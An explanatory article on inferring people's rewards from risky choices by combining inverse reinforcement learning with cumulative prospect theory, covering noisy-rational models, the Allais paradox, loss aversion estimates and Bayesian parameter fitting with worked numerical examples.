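# Inferring what people want from risky choices: inverse reinforcement learning with prospect theory

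## Why do standard models read cautious choices as mistakes?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from what they do. A program observes someone's choices, assumes how those choices depend on what the person wants, and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to every outcome or step. Engineers use the result to build machines that imitate skilled people, predict their actions or act on their behalf. Most of this work assumes that people choose the highest expected reward but occasionally make mistakes. When choices involve risk, however, people depart from this assumption in regular ways. For example, many prefer a sure gain to a gamble that pays more on average. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described many such departures in cumulative prospect theory (CPT), in which people judge gains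 and losses relative to a reference point and weight probabilities nonlinearly. Researchers have since built the theory into reward inference.

### From behaviour back to reward

At each junction, a woman driving to work is in some state (her location and the time of day) and can choose from a few actions, such as turning left or driving straight on. Each action leads to the next state with some probability. For example, the bridge is usually quick but jams on some mornings. Each stretch of road carries a reward, which here is mostly negative because driving takes time, uses fuel and is stressful. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of choices in sequence. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each one.

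Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the policy that collects the most of a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) finds a reward that would explain the routes the driver actually takes. If she adds five minutes every day to avoid the motorway, she presumably dislikes motorways.

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, restate the task as determining the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances and, if one exists, a model of the environment. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell supplied the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, but they encountered a difficulty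 that remains today, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. Economists had meanwhile developed a very similar framework called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how closely the mathematics of the two fields now agrees.

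Real drivers are also imperfect, and sometimes no sensible reward makes all their routes optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) therefore gives every possible route a probability. The probabilities must reproduce the average features of the observed routes, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Of the distributions that do this, the method chooses the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no further preference among routes. Routes with equal reward are then equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The researchers fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back from training, the predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72% for a model that picks the fastest route.

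That is a good result, but it didn't involve risk. Ziebart and colleagues treated the road network as deterministic, so a driver who turns left always ends up on the left-hand road. For problems with uncertain outcomes, they made the mathematics tractable by assuming that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

### The noisy-rational model

The same exponential rule, applied to a single choice, is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational. The chance that a person takes action a is

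P(a) = exp(θ · R(a)) / Σ exp(θ · R(a′))

where R(a) is the expected reward of the action and the sum runs over all the actions on offer. The number θ, zero or larger, is the rationality coefficient. (Many papers write β for it, a letter that CPT needs for something else.) At θ = 0 the person picks at random. As θ grows, the choices follow reward more and more closely, until in the limit the person always takes the best option.

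Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), argue for this formula by supposing that a person accepts any way of choosing whose expected reward is within some margin of the maximum. If the modeller assumes nothing else about her and again takes the distribution of greatest entropy, the result is the formula above, with a lower θ for a wider margin. They conclude that Boltzmann rationality and this kind of bounded rationality are equivalent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) takes the opposite view, because a perfectly Boltzmann chooser would need perfect estimates of the rewards. Both points seem right to the extent that they concern different stages of a decision. The formula allows for carelessness in choosing but not for misjudging what the options are worth, and misjudgement is what matters once the options involve probabilities.

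The coefficient θ also can't be estimated from choices alone. Only the product of θ and R appears in the formula, so doubling every reward and halving θ changes no prediction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating θ requires a calibration reward, meaning some choices whose rewards are already known. Practitioners mostly fix θ in advance instead. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about training AI models on people's comparisons of their outputs, still describes the Boltzmann assumption as the standard model of human decisions and a fixed coefficient as the standard approach.

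### A sure $100 against an 80% chance of $130

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), a paper on robots that work alongside people, gives an example of where the model fails. A person can have $100 for certain, or a gamble that pays $130 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. People tend to take the $100, even though the gamble has a higher expected value (0.8 × $130 = $104).

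Let reward be dollars. With two options the formula reduces to

P(sure $100) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ · (104 − 100))) = 1 / (1 + exp(4θ)).

Since θ is never negative, exp(4θ) is at least 1 and the probability is at most one half. It equals one half only at θ = 0, where the person chooses at random. A negative θ would allow a probability above one half, but the model would then also predict that people prefer a sure $100 to a sure $130. The table shows the gamble alongside the choice between those two sure amounts.

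| θ (per dollar) | Takes sure $100 over the gamble | Takes sure $130 over sure $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 49% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 12% | almost 100% |

Now suppose that 70 people out of 100 take the sure $100. The best-fitting θ is zero, which would mean that everyone chose at random, despite the clear preference for the safe option. If the data also include the easy choice, and 95% of people get it right, θ must be near 0.1. The model then predicts that 40% of people take the sure $100, which is 30 percentage points too low. No value of θ fits both choices well. As long as reward means dollars, a majority for the safe option can only count as error.

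### Expected value and expected utility

The problem so far comes from equating reward with money. Economists have long had a simple solution, which is to replace expected value with expected utility. Expected value is the probability-weighted average of the possible sums of money, while expected utility averages the utilities of those sums in the same way. Utility can be a curved function of money, so that the hundredth dollar adds less than the first.

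If utility is the square root of money, the sure $100 is worth 10 and the gamble is worth 0.8 × √130, or about 9.12, so the person prefers the sure $100. With these utilities and θ = 1, the noisy-rational formula gives the sure $100 a probability of 71%. (This θ is per unit of utility, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table.) This person would exchange the gamble for as little as $83.20 in cash. A weaker curve would also be enough, since raising money to any power below about 0.85 makes the sure $100 the better option.

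Expected utility with a curved utility function can explain why most people choose the cautious option in this example, even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kwon and colleagues therefore go too far here when they write that noisy rationality cannot represent such choices because it doesn't alter the probabilities. One cautious choice is not evidence for CPT over a curved utility. CPT's extra parameters are justified only if they help explain choices that no single utility curve can fit.

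### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

In inverse reinforcement learning proper, the learner has to infer the rewards. Some kinds of departure from the model then do harm, while others do not.

Suppose a woman values money at face value but sometimes picks the worse option by mistake, with θ = 0.1. Over many repetitions, she takes the sure $100 about 40% of the time. The learner can invert the formula and divide the logarithm of the odds by θ to get the difference in reward between the options. Here that is log(0.4/0.6) / 0.1, or about −4, so the learner correctly infers that the sure $100 is worth about $4 less to her than the gamble. Her mistakes make estimates from small samples noisy, but they average out with more data.

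Now suppose she takes the sure $100 in 70% of choices because she treats an 80% chance as if it were about 70%. By the same calculation, the sure $100 is worth about 8.5 more than the gamble. If the learner fixes the value of $100 at 100 and uses the stated probability, it has to conclude that $130 is worth only about 114 to her. More data will make this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. The error also affects predictions about other choices. The learner predicts an 81% chance that she would take a sure $130 over a sure $100, when the actual chance is 95%. For a different woman, whose utility for money does flatten out, 114 could be right, and the learner can't distinguish the two women from this gamble alone.

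Most examples in the literature involve biases other than risk attitudes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers someone who, on three trips, ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The paper's own model allows for temptation, in which people can give too much weight to immediate rewards, and from the same three trips it gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, Steinhardt and Evans describe a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the end. After she has waited six days, a noisy-rational model gives a probability near 1 that she does not care about the task. When she then completes it, the model attributes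 all her behaviour to a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to about its level before the first day. As in the 70-out-of-100 case, the model cannot represent the pattern in the choices, so it raises its noise estimate and discards the evidence.

When people regularly deviate from the best choice, the standard model predicts their behavior poorly even if the reward is known. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. The standard model still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence, because it assumes each day's deviation is an independent random error.

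It is hard to measure how much this misreading distorts inferred rewards in real people, because their true rewards are unknown. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) therefore simulates people whose rewards and biases are known. A learner that treated a systematically biased person as noisy-rational could do worse than if it had kept its initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong parameters, worked better than assuming noise. These results apply only partly to CPT, because the simulated "prospect" bias transforms rewards nonlinearly and gives losses more weight but doesn't distort probabilities.

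*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal et al., 2022) found that a noisy-rational model with a fitted coefficient, θ, can approximate many known systematic biases. Fitting θ takes little extra work and gives a better estimate of the reward than keeping it fixed. But a lower θ only makes the learner put less weight on a given kind of behaviour, which helps when other evidence is a better guide to what people want. Even if most choices are cautious, the model still treats them as noise.

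### What the inferred utility is for

How much this matters depends on what the utility function is used for. It can summarize the choices someone has made, so that a scientist can compare them across people. It can also predict what she will do next, which a robot needs to know to keep out of her way. And a machine can use it to decide what to do for her.

A reward function that predicts people's choices well may still be useless for making decisions. Evans and colleagues give the example of a man who smokes every day but wishes he could stop. A model can predict his next cigarette very well and still miss what he values. In a more extreme example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person does a boring job for 99 days for the sake of something important on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring jobs is right 99% of the time. Economists also use inferred preferences for more than forecasting.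 Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car taxes that used them to judge which reforms would leave most citizens better off. Such judgements are only as good as the assumption that people's choices reveal their welfare.

A machine can predict that the woman will probably take the sure $100 without identifying her reason, but it needs that reason to choose for her. If an extra $30 would do little for her, the machine should take the $100. If she has misjudged an 80% chance, she might thank it for taking the gamble.

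The case for using cumulative prospect theory (CPT) in reward inference rests on several claims, each of which could fail on its own. CPT has to explain choices that noisy rationality treats as errors, and explain them better than a curved utility function would. It also has to predict choices that weren't used to fit it. Even if it does both, it remains open whether a person's values can be separated from her attitude to risk, and which of the two a machine should act on.

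## What does cumulative prospect theory say people compute?

A curved utility function was enough to explain choosing the sure $100. People also make choices that no utility function can explain, and researchers developed CPT to account for them.

### Choices that no utility curve fits

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. Most people take the certain million. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people choose the chance at $5 million.

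Let the utility of nothing be zero. Taking the certain million means that u($1m) is greater than 0.10 · u($5m) + 0.89 · u($1m), so 0.11 · u($1m) is greater than 0.10 · u($5m). The second choice means the reverse, so no utility function allows both.

In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers a version with no stated probabilities. The payoffs depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index.

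| Option | Change under 30 | 30 to 35 | Over 35 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem I, f | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| Problem I, g | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Problem II, f′ | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Problem II, g′ | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

Within each problem, both options pay the same if the change is under 30 points. Under expected utility, that shared payoff doesn't affect the choice, so the two problems are equivalent. Yet 53% of the managers chose f in the first and g′ in the second. Among 98 Stanford students betting on a football game, some of them for real money, 46% made the corresponding switch.

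The fourfold pattern of risk attitudes comes from the same paper. Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts, and worked out the sure amount that each student treated as equal to each gamble. These are some of the medians:

| Gamble | Expected value | Median cash equivalent | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | Seeks it |
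| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | Avoids it |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Avoids it |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Seeks it |

Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern. The pattern is easy to misremember. For example, *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020), a paper on inferring rewards from two interacting agents, describes people as risk-seeking for gains and risk-averse for losses. This is true only of the two 5% rows.

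No utility curve that always rises with money could produce these prices, however wavy it is. Suppose u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. The median student valued a 25% chance of $100 at $25 and a 50% chance at $36, so u($25) = 0.25 and u($36) = 0.5. The median student also valued a 50% chance of $50 at $21, so u($21) is half of u($50). Since u($50) must exceed u($36), u($21) must be greater than 0.25, which would give $21 a higher utility than $25.

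### Rabin's argument about small stakes

In 2000, Matthew Rabin published an argument about bets that many people refuse. Suppose a woman turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, and would do so however rich she was. If she maximises the expected utility of her wealth, her utility curve must bend enough for her to refuse the bet.

Let r be the utility she would lose along with $100. Since she refuses the bet, winning $110 adds at most r. She would refuse again if she were $110 richer, and because the curve keeps flattening, the next $110 adds at most 10/11 of r. The $110 after that adds at most (10/11)² of r, and so on. The whole series sums to 11r, so no prize can be worth that much to her. Losing $1,100, on the other hand, costs her at least 11r, because each further $100 hurts at least as much as the first. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,100 or winning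 a billion dollars. (A tighter count brings the loss down to $1,000, the figure Rabin gave.)

Hardly anyone is that cautious. The argument holds only if she would refuse the small bet over a wide range of wealth, but that seems a fair description of people who dislike such bets. Something other than the curvature of utility over wealth must explain their dislike.

### Gains and losses from a reference point

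CPT replaces wealth with gains and losses, measured from a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to compare an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning x. The median x that made the two equally attractive was $112, so an extra $30 of possible loss required an extra $62 of possible gain. Another question raised every fixed amount by $70, so that nobody could lose anything. Lowering the worst outcome by $30 then required raising the best outcome by only $29. An extra $70 barely changes anyone's wealth, but it turned the possible losses into gains.

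The theory doesn't specify where the reference point lies. Tversky and Kahneman say people first frame a choice, by representing the options to themselves, and then value the options, but they admit that they have no formal theory of framing. For a laboratory bet, the natural reference point is the money the person has now. It is less obvious for the woman driving to work, because a 30-minute trip is a loss if she expected 25 minutes and a gain if she feared 40. Modellers often choose a reference point for convenience. Tian and colleagues set it at zero and consider only positive rewards, so their model has no losses and loss aversion has no effect.

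Once x is a gain or loss from the reference point, the value function turns it into felt value:

v(x) = x^α for x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^β for x < 0

Here "value function" always means v, not expected future reward as in planning algorithms. The exponents α and β produce diminishing sensitivity when they are below 1. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median of 0.88 for both, at which winning $200 feels about 1.84 times as good as winning $100. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. At its median estimate of 2.25, losing $100 feels 2.25 times as bad as winning $100 feels good.

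The kink at zero resolves Rabin's puzzle. With the median parameters, including the probability weights below, a person accepts a 50-50 bet only if the possible gain is at least about 2.7 times the possible loss. She refuses to risk losing $100 to win $110, but she accepts risking $1,000 to win $3,000.

### Weights in place of probabilities

CPT also replaces probabilities with weights. Tversky and Kahneman used one function for gains and another for losses:

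w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

w⁻(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

If γ or δ equals 1, the weight is just the probability. The median estimates were γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69, which give these weights:

| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 0.80 | 0.607 | 0.669 |
| 0.90 | 0.712 | 0.775 |
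| 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.945 |

People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. This produces the fourfold pattern and, according to Tversky and Kahneman, helps explain why lotteries and insurance are both popular. The weights change fastest near probabilities of 0 and 1. Raising the probability of a gain from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.088 to its weight, about ten times as much as raising it from 0.10 to 0.11. Allais's subjects also responded more strongly to the first increase than to the second.

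However, the median parameters don't reproduce Allais's example. With γ = 0.61, the formulas predict the paradox only if the larger prize is worth between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as the smaller one, and an exponent of 0.88 makes $5 million worth 4.1 times as much as $1 million. If the larger prize is $1.5 million instead, the formulas predict the switch. The largest prize in the 1992 gambles was only $400, so it isn't surprising that the fitted curve is too straight for prizes in the millions.

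The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another weighting function in 1998, whose simplest form is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^c)

with c between 0 and 1. It has a similar inverse-S shape and always crosses the true probability at 1/e, or about 0.37. With c = 0.65, an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.69. Prelec's function also rises with probability for every positive c, which the 1992 formula doesn't do for every γ. At γ = 0.2, the 1992 formula gives a 1% chance more weight (0.075) than a 50% chance (0.054). Kwon and colleagues allow any γ from 0 to 1 in their model of a robot's human partner, so a fitting program could end up in that region.

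### Where the median parameters come from

Many later papers use the five medians (0.88, 0.88, 2.25, 0.61 and 0.69) as if they applied to everyone. They come from the 25 Berkeley and Stanford students, who had no special training in decision theory. Each student attended three one-hour sessions and received a flat $25. A computer displayed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven amounts narrowed the range in which the student's preference switched, and the midpoint of that range was the gamble's cash equivalent. The study used 56 gambles that offered only gains or only losses, and eight other problems, six of which involved both.

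Tversky and Kahneman then fitted the formulas to each student's answers by nonlinear regression and took the median of each parameter across students. They presented the result as a compact description of the data and trusted the qualitative patterns more. Their caution was justified, because the prices students gave for the same gamble in different sessions had an average correlation of only 0.55. The five medians also needn't describe any one student. Together they imply the required gain of 2.7 times the loss, whereas the median student asked for about twice the loss.

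The students' choices had no financial consequences, but Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments by Kachelmeier and Shehata in Beijing, where students could earn about three times their monthly income in one session. Those students still priced a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value, so people overweight small chances even when real money is at stake. But they showed little risk aversion at moderate and high probabilities, the half of the pattern that matters for the sure $100. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the method, which asked for selling prices, because people tend to set those high.

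### Why the weights became cumulative

In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) weighted the probability of each outcome separately. Their theory covered gambles with only a few outcomes, and this rule goes wrong when there are more.

Weighting each outcome's probability separately can give a worse gamble a higher value. For example, one gamble has a 50% chance of paying $100. Another has a 10% chance each of paying $100, $99, $98, $97 and $96. Both otherwise pay nothing, so the second is clearly worse. But a 10% chance has a weight of 0.186, and five of these add up to 0.93, while a 50% chance has a weight of only 0.42. Separate weighting therefore values the worse gamble at 52.7 and the better one at 24.2. Economists call this a violation of stochastic dominance. The 1979 theory avoided it by assuming that people first throw out any option that is obviously dominated.

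The 1992 version borrows a repair that other economists, beginning with John Quiggin, had developed. It ranks the outcomes and applies the weighting function to cumulative probabilities:

- weight of a gain = w⁺(probability of at least this much) − w⁺(probability of more)
- weight of a loss = w⁻(probability of a loss at least this bad) − w⁻(probability of a worse one)

An outcome's weight is now the amount it adds to the weighted cumulative probability, counting down from the best gain or up from the worst loss. The value V of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's weight times its v(x). In the example, the five similar prizes share the 0.42 weight of a 50% chance, and the worse gamble's value is 23.9, just below the better one's. However, people do sometimes choose a dominated option when the dominance is hard to see, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that the cumulative version can't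 explain those choices.

### The sure $100 again

All the parts are now in place for the choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The reference point is what the person has now, so both options are gains. The sure amount has a weight of 1:

V(sure $100) = 100^0.88 ≈ 57.5

For the gamble, the weight of 0.8 is about 0.61, and the chance of nothing contributes zero:

V(gamble) = w⁺(0.8) · 130^0.88 ≈ 0.607 × 72.5 ≈ 44.0

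The safe option is worth much more to this person than the gamble, which is worth about as much as $74 in cash, although its expected value is $104. Nearly all of the difference between those two amounts comes from the probability weight. With the true probability, the gamble's value would be 0.8 × 72.5, or about 58.0, which is slightly higher than the safe option's.

Kwon and colleagues combine this with noisy choice by replacing expected reward with V in the noisy-rational formula. Any positive rationality coefficient θ then gives the safe option a majority. But the median parameters make that majority too large for the invented data of the previous section, where 70% took the sure $100 over the gamble and 95% took a sure $130 over a sure $100. Setting θ to 0.2 (now per unit of V) matches the 95% but gives 94% for the sure $100 over the gamble. A weight of about 0.73 for the 80% chance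 would fit both figures. A modeller therefore has to estimate the weights from the people being studied.

### A gamble with two gains and a loss

The cumulative rule had no visible effect in the example with the sure $100, because the gamble had only one prize. A gamble with more outcomes might instead pay $100 with probability 0.2, pay $50 with probability 0.3 and lose $50 with probability 0.5. Its expected value is $10.

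| Outcome | How the weight arises | Weight | v(x) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$100 | w⁺(0.2) | 0.261 | 57.5 | 15.0 |
| +$50 | w⁺(0.5) − w⁺(0.2) | 0.160 | 31.3 | 5.0 |
| −$50 | w⁻(0.5) | 0.454 | −70.4 | −31.9 |

The total is −11.9, so the person refuses the gamble, and having to take it would feel as bad as losing about $6.70 for certain. A 30% chance on its own would have a weight of 0.318, but the $50 prize gets half of that because it lies in the middle of the ranking, where the weighting function is fairly flat.

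The three weights add up to 0.875. The 1992 theory allows this because gains and losses have separate weighting functions. Kwon and colleagues add a step that divides the weights by their sum so that they total 1. This changes the gamble's value from −11.9 to −13.6. The person still refuses, but the extra step can change which of two mixed gambles looks better when their weights have different sums.

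Loss aversion can also explain some choices without probability weighting. Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, compare a 95% chance of €20 with a bet that wins €50 with probability 0.51, wins nothing with probability 0.05 and loses €5 with probability 0.44. The bet has the higher expected value, €23.30 against €19, but they write that most people prefer the safer option and that expected utility can't explain why. CPT with the median parameters favours the safer option by about 11.1 to 9.4. (The paper gives 10.19 for the bet, which doesn't change the order.) The value function v with the true probabilities also favours the safer option, by 13.3 to 11.9. Expected utility as they define it allows a curve of that shape, so it can explain the preference. Their example therefore supports a kink at zero but is not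 evidence for probability weighting.

### Do the patterns replicate?

Much of the evidence comes from small samples of students, so the best test so far is a large replication of the original study. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They updated the sums of money, and everyone answered every question. When they pooled the countries, a clear majority chose in the original direction on 94% of the questions. The theory's real predictions are about pairs of questions, such as the two in the Allais paradox, and 12 of the 13 pairs replicated.

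Across countries and questions, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The replication rate for single questions ranged from 69% to 94% by country. The reflection effect, in which attitudes to risk reverse when gains become losses, was the least reliable, replicating in 73% of cases across countries and pairs of questions. One pair replicated in only 16% of countries, largely because people had no clear preference to reverse.

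Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory can account for 91% of the choice patterns and expected utility for about 44%. But a person flipping coins would match prospect theory 75% of the time, because a pair of two-way choices has four possible patterns and they count three as compatible with the theory. It is more informative that 47% of the patterns fit prospect theory alone, compared with the 25% that coin flips would give.

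When a machine has to model one particular person, individual consistency matters more than what the majority chooses, and the evidence for individual consistency is weaker. The number of pairs on which a participant followed prospect theory and violated expected utility was most often five. The study also didn't estimate the 1992 parameters, and a pattern that replicates everywhere could still come from confusion about the questions.

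### How large is loss aversion?

Loss aversion is the most disputed part of the theory. Collins, in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, cites the psychologist Eldad Yechiam, who notes that Kahneman and Tversky argued strongly for it in their 1979 paper without reporting any experiment that supported it. Many experiments have followed, but their estimates of its size differ.

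Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10, a little below the 1992 estimate of 2.25. Few features of the studies' designs were strongly related to the estimates. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, found a much lower value. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports that value as 1.31, from 17 studies of gambles with both gains and losses. It also cites a third meta-analysis, of consumers' choices between brands, with estimates of 1.49 and 1.73. Brown and colleagues' broader collection is better for estimating a general average, but the set of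 gambling studies is arguably more relevant to inferring rewards from risky choices, although it is much smaller.

Part of the disagreement may come from how experimenters choose the amounts. Walasek and Stewart (2015) found that people looked loss-averse when gains ran up to $40 and losses only to $20, but not when both had the same range. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a similar result from Zeif and Yechiam, who reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion with its original procedure but found none for small amounts in five studies with symmetric gains and losses (2,001 participants). Spektor, Kellen and colleagues (2024) note that loss aversion can even reverse depending on the context, which makes it doubtful that λ is a fixed trait that a machine could measure once and reuse. People also differ from one another, and Chapman and colleagues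 (2024) classed about a quarter of participants in college-aged laboratory samples as gain-seeking, the opposite of loss-averse.

The disputed range of λ is wide enough to change predictions. In the gamble with two gains and a loss, the person is indifferent between accepting and refusing when λ is about 1.41, so she refuses at Brown and colleagues' average but accepts at the 1.31 from the narrower set.

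## How are risk parameters estimated from single choices?

Published estimates of loss aversion differ enough to reverse the prediction for a single gamble, so a machine that has to predict a particular person's choices needs estimates based on that person's own choices. In the simplest version of the problem, the machine is given the reward and probability of every outcome, and only the person's attitude to risk is unknown. Kwon and colleagues make this assumption for their robots and suggest that a robot could often learn the probabilities from experience, for example by counting how often a tower of cups has fallen.

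### The likelihood of a set of choices

With the CPT value V(a) in place of expected reward, the noisy-rational formula becomes

P(a) = exp(θ · V(a)) / Σ exp(θ · V(a′))

V depends on the exponents α and β, the loss-aversion coefficient λ, and the weighting parameters γ and δ. With the rationality coefficient θ, that makes six unknowns. Any six values give a probability for each choice the woman made. If one choice doesn't influence the next, the probability of the whole set is the product:

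L = P(choice 1) × P(choice 2) × … × P(choice n)

This product is the likelihood, and maximum-likelihood fitting searches for the six values that make it largest. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020), in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, compare the method to guessing the temperature from whether it is snowing. If it is snowing, 30°F is a much better guess than 60°F. But if it never snows, 60°F and 100°F are equally good guesses, however many days are observed.

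Suppose the woman chooses ten times between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130, and takes the sure $100 seven times. If P is the model's probability that she takes the sure $100 on each choice, the likelihood of that sequence is P⁷ × (1 − P)³. This is highest at P = 0.7, where it equals 0.0022, compared with 0.0010 at P = 0.5. Infinitely many sets of parameters give a probability of 70%, and they all fit these ten choices equally well.

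The estimates also depend on which formulas the modeller combines. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory's functional menagerie*, fitted 256 combinations of value function, weighting function and choice rule to experimental data and found that the components interacted significantly. The best combination used a power value function, Prelec's weighting function and the exponential choice rule.

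### Sampling with Metropolis-Hastings

Maximum likelihood returns one set of parameter values, even when many others fit almost as well. A Bayesian fit keeps all the plausible sets. It multiplies the prior, which is the probability of each set before the choices are observed, by the likelihood. The result is proportional to the posterior, the probability of each set given the choices. Calculating the posterior for every combination of six parameters would take too long, so programs draw samples from it.

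Kwon and colleagues used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Start from any set of parameter values and multiply its prior by its likelihood.
2. Propose a new set by changing the values a little at random, and calculate the same product.
3. If the new product is larger, move to the new set. If it is smaller, move with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise stay.
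4. Record the current set and return to step 2.

After enough steps, the recorded sets fall in each region of parameter values in proportion to that region's posterior probability. In the ten-choice example with a flat prior, if the current set predicts 70%, the program has a 0.44 probability of accepting a proposed set that predicts 50%. It always accepts another set that predicts 70%, however different the parameters are.

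Successive samples resemble one another, so programs usually discard the early ones and must space the rest widely to make them independent. Kwon and colleagues obtained 30 independent samples of the parameters. In their online study of cup stacking, they fitted the model to a single percentage, the share of people who preferred the stable tower. Nobody could lose points, so β, λ and δ had no effect, but α, γ and θ still had to be estimated from that one percentage. The 30 samples can show some of the parameter values that would make CPT produce it, but not which values are correct.

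### Curvature or probability weighting?

The sure $100 has the higher value in CPT whenever

w⁺(0.8) < (100/130)^α

An exponent below about 0.85 with no probability weighting would explain this choice, and so would a weight below about 0.77 with an exponent of 1. The choice therefore can't separate curvature from weighting, and repeating it only makes the 70% figure more precise.

Observing other choices can help estimate the parameters. In each row of the table below, θ is set so that the model predicts a 70% chance of choosing the sure $100. The last three columns show what the same parameters predict for other choices.

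| Explanation of the 70% | α | γ | θ | 25% chance of $100 over 20% chance of $130 | Sure $8 over 5% chance of $100 | Sure $130 over sure $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature only | 0.50 | 1 | 0.96 | 55% | 90% | 79% |
| Weighting only | 1 | 0.74 | 0.095 | 42% | 45% | 94% |
| Both (1992 medians) | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.063 | 47% | 48% | 72% |

The choice between a 25% and a 20% chance is the original choice with both probabilities divided by four. This can't change which option is better without probability weighting, but it does with the weights in the other two rows. In theory, the choice separates curvature from weighting, but choices are noisy, and the difference between 55% and 47% is small. It would take about 200 repetitions, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 between the first row and the last. The choice between a sure $8 and a 5% chance of $100 would take fewer than ten.

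That choice barely distinguishes the two rows with probability weighting. A choice without risk distinguishes them much better, because it depends only on α and θ, not on the probability weights. Ten well-chosen questions can therefore narrow down the parameters more than hundreds of similar ones.

In the table, both rows with a high α have a far lower θ than the row with an α of 0.50. A larger exponent increases the differences in V, so a smaller θ gives the same choice probabilities. In *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014) found a correlation of −0.92 between the group averages of α and θ across posterior samples. In *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2022) warn that correlations this strong make parameters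 hard to estimate and interpret.

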